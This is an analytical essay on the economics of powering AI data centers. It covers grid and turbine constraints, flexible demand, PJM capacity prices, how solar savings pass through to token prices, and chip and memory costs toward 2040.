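Epoch AI expects power shortages to add months to construction times, not years. It argues that Americans have built few power plants in recent decades because they haven't needed more electricity, and that companies spending so much on chips will pay whatever it takes to run them. Tripling the price of electricity would raise the cost of a data center by only about 14%.

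To test whether electricity is the binding constraint, Epoch AI makes the aggressive assumption that American AI data centers will need 100 gigawatts by 2030 and looks for ways to supply that much power.

Two of the three largest gas turbine makers, GE Vernova and Siemens, plan to produce more than 200 gigawatts of turbines between them by 2030. They sell worldwide, and the United States provides only about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens'. If those shares hold, American buyers would get about 70 gigawatts, of which grid planners would count on roughly 57 gigawatts at peak demand. Mitsubishi Heavy and smaller makers would add to this, but many of the turbines will go to customers other than data centers.

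Solar power could add another 40 gigawatts. Epoch AI assumes that the country keeps installing 40 gigawatts of panels a year for five years, then divides the total by five because panels produce much less than their rated power. Gas and solar together would supply about 97 gigawatts, and AI would need nearly all of it. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore depends heavily on its third source, which requires hardly any construction.

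#### Flexible demand

If data centers used less power during the few hours when the grid is under most strain, they could connect to it without new power plants to cover those hours. A Duke University study cited by Epoch AI estimated that the American grid could take 76 gigawatts of new demand if data centers cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, and 126 gigawatts if they cut it by 1%.

A cut of 0.25% equals shutting down for 22 hours a year. The study spreads it over about 85 hours of partial cuts, so a data center would have to reduce its demand by about a quarter, on average, during those hours. For the one-gigawatt site, 0.25% of a year's computing is worth about $20 million, so thirty years of such cuts would cost less than leaving the site idle for one month. The site could also avoid losing any computing by running its backup generators during those hours.

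Few data centers have taken this bargain, even though it looks so good. Google has agreed to reduce its demand when needed in Indiana and Tennessee, but nobody has tried anything close to 76 gigawatts, and Epoch AI itself suspects that the estimate is too optimistic. Grid operators have to be sure that data centers will cut back when asked, because a failure to do so on the hottest day of the year could cause a blackout. PJM proposed letting data centers avoid some charges if they agreed to have their power cut first in emergencies. It would have made the cuts compulsory if too few volunteered, and data centers objected that no existing customer faced such a rule.

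CSIS also stresses that new demand needs matching capacity in the same planning region, so a national total overstates what is available to a data center in crowded Northern Virginia. I treat 76 gigawatts as an upper estimate for 2030, but even a third of it would cover a quarter of the 100 gigawatts that Epoch AI assumes.

The long waits that CSIS reports can be consistent with the short delays that Epoch AI expects, because a company whose site in Virginia may wait seven years for power can build somewhere else. CSIS describes companies moving data centers that train models to places where power is available sooner, with projects of several gigawatts in Louisiana and Mississippi. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months, which would have been impossible if every project had faced the longest waits.

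### Memory, packaging and money

Since CSIS wrote its analysis, memory has become a serious contender with power for the main bottleneck. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them busy. Making it takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as making ordinary memory does, and each new generation of AI systems uses more of it. The IEA reports that memory makers' inventories fell from almost four months' supply in late 2024 to about three weeks' a year later, as prices soared. A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation, so the shortage could last at least until late 2027.

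Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that the world's output of this memory can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year through 2027. Connecting every waiting data center to the grid wouldn't raise that limit. If power allowed 20 gigawatts of new servers a year and memory allowed 25, unlimited electricity would increase yearly additions by only a quarter before memory became the binding constraint.

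Chip packaging, the stage in which manufacturers enclose the finished silicon and provide for its power and cooling, held back production in 2025. Kauf's slides from June 2026 still list it as a bottleneck, along with memory, turbines, electrical transformers and the grid.

Money may be an even tighter limit than memory. The IEA estimates that the leading cloud and data center companies plan $715 billion of capital spending in 2026, which will absorb nearly all the cash their businesses generate. An advanced AI data center costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, including its chips, so even if all $715 billion went to such sites, it would buy only 14 to 18 gigawatts. Other companies are building too, and borrowing can raise the total, but lenders and shareholders have to believe AI will earn the money back. The IEA expects data centers to need $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026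 and 2030.

In late 2026, the main limit on AI computing varies by company. A cloud company with chips in storage needs power, a startup needs money, and a company that has both may be waiting for memory. Since these limits would cap the industry's growth at fairly similar levels, removing any one would probably speed it up only modestly.

### Plenty of power and too few chips

China builds power plants much faster than the United States, so it should be ahead in AI if electricity were the main limit everywhere. Huang cited China's faster construction in 2025 when he argued that it was going to win the AI race. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's electricity boom could help it narrow the gap.

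Electricity alone does not provide much computing capacity, as Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows. Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips, and the site is one of the largest AI data centers in the country. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to estimate that it has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

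Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, uses up to 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion. To match Colossus 2 with the same chips, Huawei would need about 14 times as many, drawing roughly 2.4 gigawatts. China added more than 300 gigawatts of solar power in 2025, so finding the electricity would be easier than getting the chips. Free electricity wouldn't reduce costs much either, because the Horinger site's power would cost only about $100 million a year even at American prices.

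The chips are much harder to get. American export controls keep Huawei from buying the best foreign chips and manufacturing technology. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte. Nvidia can therefore make chips with roughly 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei can. By 2028, Nvidia's lead in memory should shrink to 11 times, but its lead in computing per gigabyte should grow to nine times, leaving it with about 100 times as much computing power overall.

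China's less efficient chips also use up some of its advantage in power. Epoch AI expects the power capacity of Horinger's computing equipment to double by early 2028, while its computing capacity grows by only 74%. For now, another megawatt in Inner Mongolia is worth little more than its market price, whereas an American company with idle chips would pay many times that. This could change if Huawei solves its manufacturing problems, since China could then power new chips faster than the United States can.

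### When supply has had time to respond

All the waits in the table end well before 2040. A turbine ordered now should arrive around 2031, and a data center that has to wait ten years for a connection will get one in 2036. Electricity would still be the binding constraint in 2040 only if demand kept growing faster than companies can build power plants and lines.

The IEA expects data centers' electricity use to grow about 16% a year until 2030. Ten more years at that rate would bring it to about 4,200 terawatt-hours in 2040, or 13% of the electricity the world uses today. But the solar panels installed worldwide in 2025 generate about 700 terawatt-hours a year, more than the increase the IEA expects from data centers by 2030. The United States has also built power plants quickly before, adding over 220 gigawatts of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, according to CSIS.

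Electricity use at AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025. If it kept growing at that rate for ten years, it would increase 58-fold. Power companies couldn't keep up with that growth, but memory makers and investors probably couldn't either.

CSIS gives a more specific reason to expect trouble in the late 2030s. About 130 gigawatts of American coal plants are at least 40 years old, and utilities are keeping many of them open to meet the new demand. When they close, utilities will have to replace them before serving new customers. At PJM's ratings, replacing them would take about 109 gigawatts of reliable capacity, more than Epoch AI's aggressive estimate of what AI will need by 2030. Turbine makers could ease the problem by expanding now, but they are wary of building factories for a boom that may not last.

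A lasting shortage would still have a limited effect on cost, because a company that can't get a grid connection can build its own supply. Even the solar and battery system in Yuma would add only about 4% to the cost of computing. Developers can't avoid every delay this way, since they still need land, permits and equipment, but they should be able to avoid most delays over 14 years.

If Epoch AI is right, electricity will be an ordinary input again by 2040, and its price will affect the cost of computing only in proportion to its share of that cost. But if the shortage CSIS describes persists, the cost of solar panels will be a poor guide to what data centers pay, because companies will bid up the price of any site that has power. Kokotajlo expected energy to be both ten times cheaper and the limiting factor. These predictions are consistent if "limiting" means that energy is the largest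 part of the bill, but not if it means that there isn't enough energy.

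## Does cheaper generation reach the price of AI?

Electricity from the average new solar plant cost 89% less in 2025 than in 2010, by IRENA's figures, but American electricity prices fell only about a tenth in real terms. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026) estimates that the average price has risen 32% since 2010. Consumer prices in general rose by almost half over the same period.

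Solar power supplied too little of the country's electricity in those years for this to be a fair test of what it could do by 2040. Still, a saving at the solar plant has to lower five more prices in turn before it reaches someone using a chatbot: the price in the plant's sales contract, the price of electricity from all sources, the price of electricity delivered to the data center, the price of computing and the price per token. A token is a word or part of a word, and AI companies usually charge by the token.

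### The calculation

If solar power becomes k times cheaper and everyone passes on the full saving:

fall in computing cost = solar's share of generation cost × generation's share of delivered price × energy share × (1 − 1/k)

Suppose solar makes up half the cost of generation, generation makes up 60% of the delivered price, and electricity makes up 7% of the cost of computing. A tenfold fall in the cost of solar power then shrinks at each step:

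| Price | Part of it that gets cheaper | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | All of it | 90% |
| Electricity from all sources | Half | 45% |
| Delivered electricity | 60% | 27% |
| Computing | 7% | 1.9% |

Electricity for Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data center would cost 6.1 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 8.34, which would save about $160 million of the center's $8.5 billion yearly cost. A tenfold fall in the electricity price would bring it to 0.83 cents.

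The 60% is close to the 56% that one of Kokotajlo's readers implied by putting transmission and distribution at 44% of the cost. The assumption that solar makes up half of generation cost is much more generous. In PJM, the largest American grid, solar plants produced only 3.5% of the electricity in the first seven months of 2026, according to Utility Dive (2026). Here is how the result changes with the assumptions:

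| Assumption | Fall in delivered price | Fall in computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard case | 27% | 1.9% |
| Solar power becomes 2.5 times cheaper, not ten | 18% | 1.3% |
| Solar makes up all of generation cost | 54% | 3.8% |
| Solar makes up 3.5% of generation cost | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Electricity is 14% of the cost of computing | 27% | 3.8% |

It is also optimistic to assume that the full saving is passed on. If only 80% of it were passed on at each of the five steps, the price per token would fall by about 0.6%.

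### From the solar plant to the wholesale market

Developers often sell a new plant's electricity in advance through a power purchase agreement, a contract that fixes the price for many years. Companies rarely disclose these prices, but the buyer's and seller's alternatives limit the price range.

A solar developer in PJM has to charge about $57 per MWh to recover the cost of a plant. This assumes the average American construction cost of $1,180 per kilowatt, the same financing and upkeep as before, and output at 21.4% of capacity, as at PJM's solar plants in the first half of 2026. The buyer could instead buy from the market, where ENGIE Resources' *PJM Market update* (2026) puts the 2027 price at about $84 per MWh. That price covers weekday evenings as well as days, so solar power is probably worth somewhat less, but the developer can still charge more than $57.

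If solar plants became ten times cheaper to build, their electricity would cost a little less than $10 per MWh to produce, and almost half of that would be upkeep. The developer could still charge nearly as much as the buyer would pay elsewhere. Only competition from other developers would force the price down, and those developers would first need land, permits and grid connections.

In the wholesale market, by contrast, the grid operator ranks power plants' offers from cheapest to most expensive and accepts them in that order until supply meets demand, according to *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF. Every plant then receives the price of the last offer accepted, often a gas plant's. If gas sets the price at $50, a solar plant receives $50 whether its electricity costs $43 or $4.30 to generate.

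Cheaper solar lowers the market price of electricity only when developers build so many panels that the grid no longer needs gas plants at midday. The price then drops just when solar plants have the most to sell, which reduces what the next solar plant can earn.

To see where this stops, suppose gas sets a price of $50 for 18 hours a day, and developers keep adding panels until the price in the other six hours only just covers the cost of solar power. A data center that draws constant power pays the average:

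- with solar power at $43: (18 × $50 + 6 × $43) / 24 ≈ $48.30 per MWh
- with solar power at $4.30: (18 × $50 + 6 × $4.30) / 24 ≈ $38.60 per MWh

A 90% fall in the cost of solar power reduces the data center's price of generation by 20%, compared with 45% in the standard case. Solar could make up half of generation cost only if batteries stored much of its output for use in the evening and night.

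The hours without sun can also be the most expensive. In January 2026, electricity in PJM cost an average of $103 per MWh on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. and $128 at night and on weekends, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). In June, it cost $82 during those weekday hours and $39 at night and on weekends, so more solar power would have helped more then than in January.

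### Wires and reserve capacity

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, divides the wholesale cost of electricity as follows:

| Cost per MWh | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | $49.21 | $72.68 |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 |
| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 |
| Other services and administration | $1.73 | $2.32 |
| Total | $76.16 | $114.50 |

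Plant owners receive capacity payments for having their plants available in a future year, whether or not the grid needs the electricity. Solar plants earn little from these payments because PJM counts so little of their capacity at peak hours.

If the price of energy fell tenfold and the other charges stayed at their 2026 level, the total would fall from $114.50 to about $49, a factor of 2.3. A tenfold fall in Epoch AI's electricity price would bring it to $8.34 per MWh, and the transmission charge alone is more than twice that.

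Customers who take power from local lines also pay for distribution. Rivera Rivota and colleagues, who reviewed the research on American electricity prices for Columbia University's energy policy center, report that utilities' yearly investment in distribution rose 160% between 2003 and 2023, to $50.9 billion. Most of the money went to replacing old equipment and protecting against extreme weather. The price of copper has risen about 50% since 2016, which adds to the cost.

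California has plenty of sun and solar panels, but its electricity is among the most expensive in the country, at more than 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025. Wildfire costs account for about 4 cents of that, nearly as much as the entire cost of electricity from the world's average new solar plant (4.4 cents). California's rooftop solar program may add as much as another 2.5 cents for customers without panels, because customers with panels buy less from the grid and leave others to cover its fixed costs.

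Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite evidence that large wind and solar plants built for commercial reasons have lowered retail prices over the past five years. State programs that require a minimum amount of solar power have raised prices by an average of 0.25 cents per kilowatt-hour. So cheap solar power lowers customers' prices somewhat, but other costs can easily hide the reduction.

### Do data centers raise the price they pay?

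More demand can make electricity cheaper if the grid has spare capacity. If a grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 50 million MWh, its operator needs to collect $20 per MWh. If it delivers 60 million MWh without any new lines, the operator needs to collect only $16.70.

State prices up to 2024 mostly fit this pattern. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, by Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compares price trends between states and examines the effects of demand, gas prices, renewable energy, storms and wildfires. States where demand grew faster generally had smaller price increases. Ostrovsky notes that Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centers use an especially large share of the electricity, often had smaller increases than the national average.

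Companies prefer to build data centers where power is cheap and plentiful, so the comparison doesn't prove that data centers lowered prices. It also mostly covers years before the recent surge in AI demand. Utility Dive (2026), citing the laboratory's latest update, reports that the average US electricity price rose 2.6% after inflation in 2025, to 3% above its 2019 level. The states with increases included Virginia and Texas, where real prices had been falling.

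Charles River Associates' *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026) finds that data centers did not trigger increases in retail rates, with one exception. The consultancy wrote the report for the utilities' trade association, whose members profit from building lines and substations for data centers. But the report's other explanations for rate increases, such as wildfires in California and wholesale prices in the Northeast, agree with the Columbia review.

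#### The dispute over PJM

Wholesale prices in PJM rose much faster. Bloomberg's *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026) reports that the total wholesale cost averaged $136.53 per MWh in the first quarter of 2026, up from $77.78 a year earlier, and attributes the increase to data centers.

The market monitor's figures support only part of that. It estimates that data centers added $11.11 per MWh in the first half of the year by raising capacity payments. That is at most 29% of the $38.34 increase since the first half of 2025. Energy prices account for 61% of the increase, and a third of the half-year's bill came from January. MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Surge as Capacity Prices Spike on Data Center Demand* says the monitor attributed the first-quarter rise in energy prices mainly to fuel costs, congested power lines and plant owners' ability to charge more when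 the grid was under stress.

The $11.11 excludes any effect of data centers on energy and transmission prices, so the full effect of data centers could be larger. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis that found wholesale prices up to 20% higher near data centers than in places over 150 miles away.

The capacity payments are in dispute. PJM buys capacity at auction to meet its own forecast of peak demand. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for 2024 to $329 for 2026 and $334 for 2027. It reached its legal maximum again in July 2026 (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). Monitoring Analytics attributes $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the charges from the last four auctions to existing and expected data centers.

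The research firm SemiAnalysis puts much of the blame on PJM instead. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) rebuilds the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. It argues that PJM undercounts the capacity of its existing plants by about 4 gigawatts, partly because gas turbines produce more power in cold air and owners have made plants more reliable in winter. It puts the cost of these errors at about $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. PJM also pays old plants the same price it offers to attract new ones, so a small shortage raises the price of the whole fleet's capacity.

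ITIF also blames market design, rather than demand from data centers, for raising household bills. Texas has no capacity auction and pays generators only for the electricity they deliver. Data centers are growing quickly there too, but Texas hasn't had a comparable price shock.

That goes too far, because PJM's rules produce very high prices only when there is a shortage or a forecast of one. Texas also connects new power plants faster, which could keep prices down under any market design. The monitor and SemiAnalysis can both be right, since either a few gigawatts less demand or a few gigawatts more supply would have made the auctions much cheaper. Their estimates overlap, so adding them would count some dollars twice.

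Forecasts of demand from data centers have already proved unreliable. PJM planned an emergency purchase of 6,800 megawatts of capacity, but utilities then cut their forecasts for large customers. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies now think as little as 630 megawatts may be enough (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). In November, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to delay its December auction until it removes data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

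The rise in the average PJM wholesale cost from $76.16 to $114.50 affects the cost of AI more than a tenfold fall in the cost of solar power would. If Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data center paid that average, the rise would add about $270 million a year, or 3.2% of its total cost. The fall in solar costs would save 1.9%.

### From the electricity bill to the price of a token

A data center owner whose electricity gets cheaper can cut prices or keep the saving. If the owner already rents out every chip, cutting prices brings in no extra business. The saving reaches customers only when it leads companies to build more data centers and compete for those customers, and a shortage of memory or grid connections prevents that.

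Anthropic rents computing capacity at Colossus, Elon Musk's data center complex in Tennessee, for $1.25 billion a month. The capacity uses 300 megawatts, according to Crooks's *AI companies seek solutions to avoid raising electricity prices*, which draws on a financial filing by Musk's company SpaceX. The rent comes to $50 million a year per megawatt, nearly six times Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of owning and running a megawatt of a typical new site.

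Crooks, who writes for Wood Mackenzie, estimates that electricity is at most about 5% of the rent Anthropic pays SpaceX, even though the site uses relatively expensive gas turbines. The true share is probably smaller. At Rabobank's highest estimate for on-site power, $165 per MWh, running 300 megawatts all year costs about $430 million, or 2.9% of the rent. At Epoch AI's grid price, the share would be 1.5%, and the tenfold fall in solar costs would lower the rent by only 0.4%, assuming SpaceX passed on the saving.

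An AI company also pays researchers, trains new models and tries to make a profit, so electricity is probably an even smaller part of the price per token. At Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 watt-hours each, a million short chatbot replies use about $50 of electricity. In the standard case, that falls by $13.50, to about $36.50. A saving that small is unlikely to affect what anyone charges for a million replies.

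Competition should reduce these margins by 2040, and more of any saving would then reach customers. But electricity's share of the price would rise only to its share of the cost, which is about 7% in Epoch AI's model.

### What energy shocks show

If electricity strongly affects the price of AI, computing should have become more expensive when energy prices jumped.

Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped after the war with Iran began in late February 2026, which cut off about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas. Epoch AI reports that gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen about 70% by April. If electricity prices there rose by as much, which can happen when gas plants set the price, a data center where energy makes up 7% of costs would have cost about 5% more to run. The extra electricity for an H100 would have cost about 8 cents an hour, while renting one costs roughly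 $2 an hour.

The price of a finished AI chip would rise even less. In Epoch AI's example of a $40,000 chip, about $300 pays for the factory's electricity. A 70% increase in that cost would add $210, or about 0.5%, to the chip's price. Nvidia and TSMC could easily absorb that, since TSMC keeps more than half of its revenue as operating profit and Nvidia keeps 70–75% of its revenue after production costs.

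The shock barely affected American data centers. The United States produces more gas than it uses, and its export terminals were full before the war, so foreign buyers couldn't bid up the American price. In September, gas for October delivery still cost only about $2.89 per million British thermal units. Since a large share of the world's AI data centers are in the United States, customers elsewhere could often use computing that cost no more to supply than before.

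Europe's energy crisis in 2022 was a larger shock, but hardly any of today's market for tokens existed then, because ChatGPT did not appear until the end of November that year. Epoch AI notes that European gas prices went above $40 per million British thermal units and that, as far as its author knows, most of the continent's more profitable factories stayed open. This suggests that high-margin companies can withstand expensive energy, but it doesn't show what they charged their customers.

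The evidence on cloud and token prices is thin. Epoch AI bases its conclusions about the war on electricity's share of costs, not on a comparison of rents before and after the shock. Even with good price data, the effect of electricity costs would be hard to see. If the price of a given level of AI falls tenfold a year, as Altman estimates, it falls by 5% about every eight days. Chip rents would be a better measure because they don't include improvements in the models, but they also depend on demand for chips.

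A longer crisis would be easier to detect. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a one-year closure of the strait could raise European gas prices to almost four times their level before the war. If electricity prices also quadrupled, an affected data center would cost about 21% more to run.

Electricity prices also tend to respond more to increases in fuel costs than to decreases. Rivera Rivota and colleagues find that American utilities pass on higher gas costs through automatic adjustments to customers' bills, while savings from cheap gas arrive more slowly and are smaller. Regulators take time to change rates, and utilities may have already agreed to buy fuel at the old price. If solar savings arrive the same way, part of a fall in solar costs in the late 2030s might not reach bills by 2040.

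### Contracts and power plants of one's own

A company can avoid some of the steps between the solar plant and the data center by buying electricity directly from the plant. Suppose a data center in PJM gets 30% of its electricity through a contract at $57 per MWh. If new plants became ten times cheaper and the company could sign a new contract at $10, its average electricity cost would fall by $14 per MWh. That is 17% of Epoch AI's price of $83.40, and it would lower the cost of computing by 1.2%. The company would still pay transmission and capacity charges, and the market price for electricity at night.

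Generating all the power on site removes most of those charges but requires a lot of storage. The solar system in Yuma, with batteries and a little diesel, supplies electricity at $131 per MWh:

| Change in the cost of equipment | Electricity cost in Yuma | Computing cost compared with a site on the grid today |
|---|---|---|
| None | $131 | 4% higher |
| Panels become ten times cheaper | $78 | 0.5% lower |
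| Panels and batteries become ten times cheaper | $28 | 4.6% lower |

Cheaper panels alone would barely make the Yuma system competitive with grid power at $83.40. If batteries also got cheaper, the saving would be more than twice the 1.9% in the standard case. Kokotajlo's data centers beside solar farms therefore benefit more from cheap solar power than data centers on the grid, but only if storage gets cheaper too.

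Crooks says that grid power is usually cheaper and more reliable than on-site power. Building a data center next to an existing power plant doesn't always avoid network costs. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees American wholesale electricity markets, has ordered PJM to write rules for such arrangements. A plant can't leave the grid to serve a data center unless its owner or the technology company pays for the transmission upgrades this requires.

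### Making data centers pay more

Governments are trying to stop data centers from raising other customers' bills, mostly by charging them more. Oregon requires utilities to charge data centers a different rate from other industries. Delaware paused new connections above 25 megawatts while it wrote a special tariff, and Ohio has been preparing one too. In March 2026, seven technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to pay for the new power plants and grid upgrades they need, whether or not they use the electricity. The pledge has no penalties for companies that break it.

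It can be hard to tell who should pay. Crooks points out that when data centers push up the price of gas or transformers, every buyer pays more, and no tariff can trace the increase to a particular site. New power lines also usually serve many customers. In 2024, customers in seven PJM states were responsible for $4.3 billion in transmission costs to connect data centers, according to an analysis that Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite.

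Some data centers receive discounts instead. Utilities often negotiate confidential contracts with them, and if the price is less than the cost of serving the site, other customers make up the difference. But a study of sites in four states found that in 2025 a typical 100-megawatt data center paid its utility about $3.4 million more than it cost to serve. At that rate, the figure for a one-gigawatt site would be roughly $34 million, or 0.4% of Epoch AI's total.

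The new rules could cost data centers considerably more than that. Monitoring Analytics wants them to buy their capacity in a separate auction. It estimates that data centers added $6.3 billion to the charges from the latest regular auction, when PJM's forecast included 21.5 gigawatts of data center demand. If data centers paid the full $6.3 billion themselves, the extra charge would be about $290 million a year per gigawatt. That is 3.4% of the cost of Epoch AI's data center, and nearly twice what the data center would save if solar power became ten times cheaper.

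These charges could also last a long time. The grid operator PJM plans to start the emergency purchase in March 2027 and assign the cost to the large customers that need the capacity (PJM, 2026). Boswall and colleagues say the contracts will run until 2043. Anyone who has to pay for a gas plant under one of these contracts in 2040 will still have to pay, even if solar power is much cheaper by then.

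### Electricity prices toward 2040

Traders don't expect a large fall in power prices this decade. In September 2026, weekday daytime and evening power in PJM cost about $84 per MWh for delivery in 2027, $85 for 2028 and $81.50 for 2029. Assuming inflation of 2.5% a year, that is a real decline of about 4% a year between 2027 and 2029, compared with the 15.2% a year needed for a tenfold fall by 2040.

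Gas may keep electricity prices high for longer. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) forecasts that between 2026 and 2030, growing gas exports will make American electricity prices more exposed to foreign gas prices and wars. New export terminals would weaken the protection that American data centers had when the Strait of Hormuz closed. Cheap solar power would then be more valuable because it would replace more expensive fuel, but electricity prices could still rise.

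Official projections for the 2030s don't show anything close to a tenfold fall in electricity prices either. The US Energy Information Administration's long-range outlooks have generally projected fairly level real prices for decades ahead. These outlooks could underestimate solar power, as many earlier forecasts did, but delivered prices are less likely than panel costs to fall far below forecasts because they include network costs. If generation made up 60% of Epoch AI's delivered price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, making it free would still leave 3.3 cents, four times the price that Kokotajlo's forecast requires.

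## Chips: the price and the electricity of a computation

Free electricity would make AI computing only 7% cheaper, so any large fall in its cost has to come mostly from the equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the computing power that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, the chips needed for a given amount of computation get a third cheaper each year.

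### Measuring the price of arithmetic

Epoch AI adds up the computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides it by what the buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

The calculations cover 24 chips. Performance here means the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers gets the same score as one that does 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so switching to shorter numbers mostly doesn't count as progress.

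Nearly all the growth came after mid-2024, when buyers began moving to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the GB200 and GB300. These averages follow from Epoch AI's sales data:

| Quarter | Computing power per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Blackwell's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Mid-2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Late 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Mid-2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
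| Late 2025 | 2.33 | 79% |

A chip's price changes little while it is on sale. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and still cost $26,000 in 2025. The average therefore rises when buyers switch to a new generation and stalls in between.

Three years, with one such switch, is a short period from which to infer a trend. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year, and comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40%. The GB300's high score also depends on 4-bit arithmetic. According to Nvidia's specifications, it performs 50% more 4-bit operations per second than the GB200 but no more 8-bit operations, so a customer who needs 8 bits gets slightly worse value from the newer chip.

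A longer comparison gives the same rate of improvement, 49% a year. The GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and has about 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar rose 37-fold in nine years.

### Which gains can continue

Part of that 37-fold gain can't happen again. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that only multiply grids of numbers, which is most of the computation in a neural network. Its V100 chip did 16-bit arithmetic about four times as fast with them as without. Without that factor of four, performance per dollar would have grown about 28% a year. A chip built for one kind of neural network could gain from specialization again, but it would lose most of its value if AI companies switched to another kind.

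Shrinking transistors used to make chips faster without making them hotter, because smaller transistors could run at lower voltages. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* explains that this pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s, when lower voltages began to cause leaking current, noise and unreliable chips. Shrinking transistors no longer saves much money either. A wafer, the silicon disc on which TSMC makes chips, reportedly cost about $10,000 with the company's 7-nanometer process of 2018 and costs about $30,000 with its newest, 2-nanometer process. The newer process fits a little over three times as many transistors for arithmetic into the same area, so each one costs almost as much as before. Transistors for on-chip memory have shrunk much less.

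Using shorter numbers lowers the price per FLOP, though Epoch AI's measure leaves out most of this gain. Halving the length of a number roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second and halves the data it has to move. Developers have gone from 32 bits to 16 and 8, and some models now run on 4. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then 1, so at most a factor of about four remains. Models also lose accuracy when their numbers get too short.

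Linking more chips into one system lets them run closer to their peak speed, though it doesn't raise that peak. A GB200 rack connects 72 chips closely enough to work almost like a single large one. Meta reported that its chips ran at 38–43% of their peak speed while training its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Running them at full peak speed would have cut the cost of that run by a factor of about two and a half, but no system gets close to that speed.

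Kokotajlo's prediction that computation would become 100 times cheaper could come true even if progress slows from its recent pace. The A100, the standard AI chip when he wrote his list, scores about 0.64 on the scale in the table, and the GB300 scores 2.33. That 3.6-fold improvement leaves a factor of about 28, so performance per dollar would have to grow 27% a year until 2040, slightly more slowly than the long-run rate without tensor cores. If growth stayed at 49% a year, computation would become about 270 times cheaper between 2026 and 2040. Growth closer to the slower rate seems more likely, because transistors are barely getting cheaper and every AI chip already has tensor cores.

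### What a chip costs to make

Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chip costs about $6,400 to produce, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Nvidia keeps about 80% of the selling price as gross margin, which implies a price of roughly $32,000.

| Part of the B200 | Production cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
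| Logic dies, the silicon that does the arithmetic | Less than $960 |
| Other parts and packaging losses | About $1,400 or more |

Epoch AI built this estimate from public reporting, company disclosures and analysts' studies of disassembled hardware, because manufacturers publish few exact costs. The estimate covers the chip module but not the server around it.

The price of a finished chip hardly depends on the price of wafers, even though wafers have become expensive. The logic dies in a $32,000 chip cost less than $960, so doubling the wafer price would raise the chip's price by at most about 3%. Memory matters more. Epoch AI finds that, across all AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13–14%.

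### The memory shortage

Those estimates predate the worst of the price increases. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked layers of DRAM, the working memory in nearly every computer. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites the research firm Counterpoint, which found that worldwide DRAM revenue was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while shipments had grown only about 4%. The average price must have risen about 4.5-fold.

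Higher memory prices make new chips more expensive to produce. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027 for HBM4, the next generation of high-bandwidth memory. The 192 gigabytes of memory in a B200 cost $2,900, or a little under $2 per gigabit. At the forecast HBM4 prices, the same amount of memory would cost $4,600 to $8,400, and the chip would cost $8,100 to $11,900 to make.

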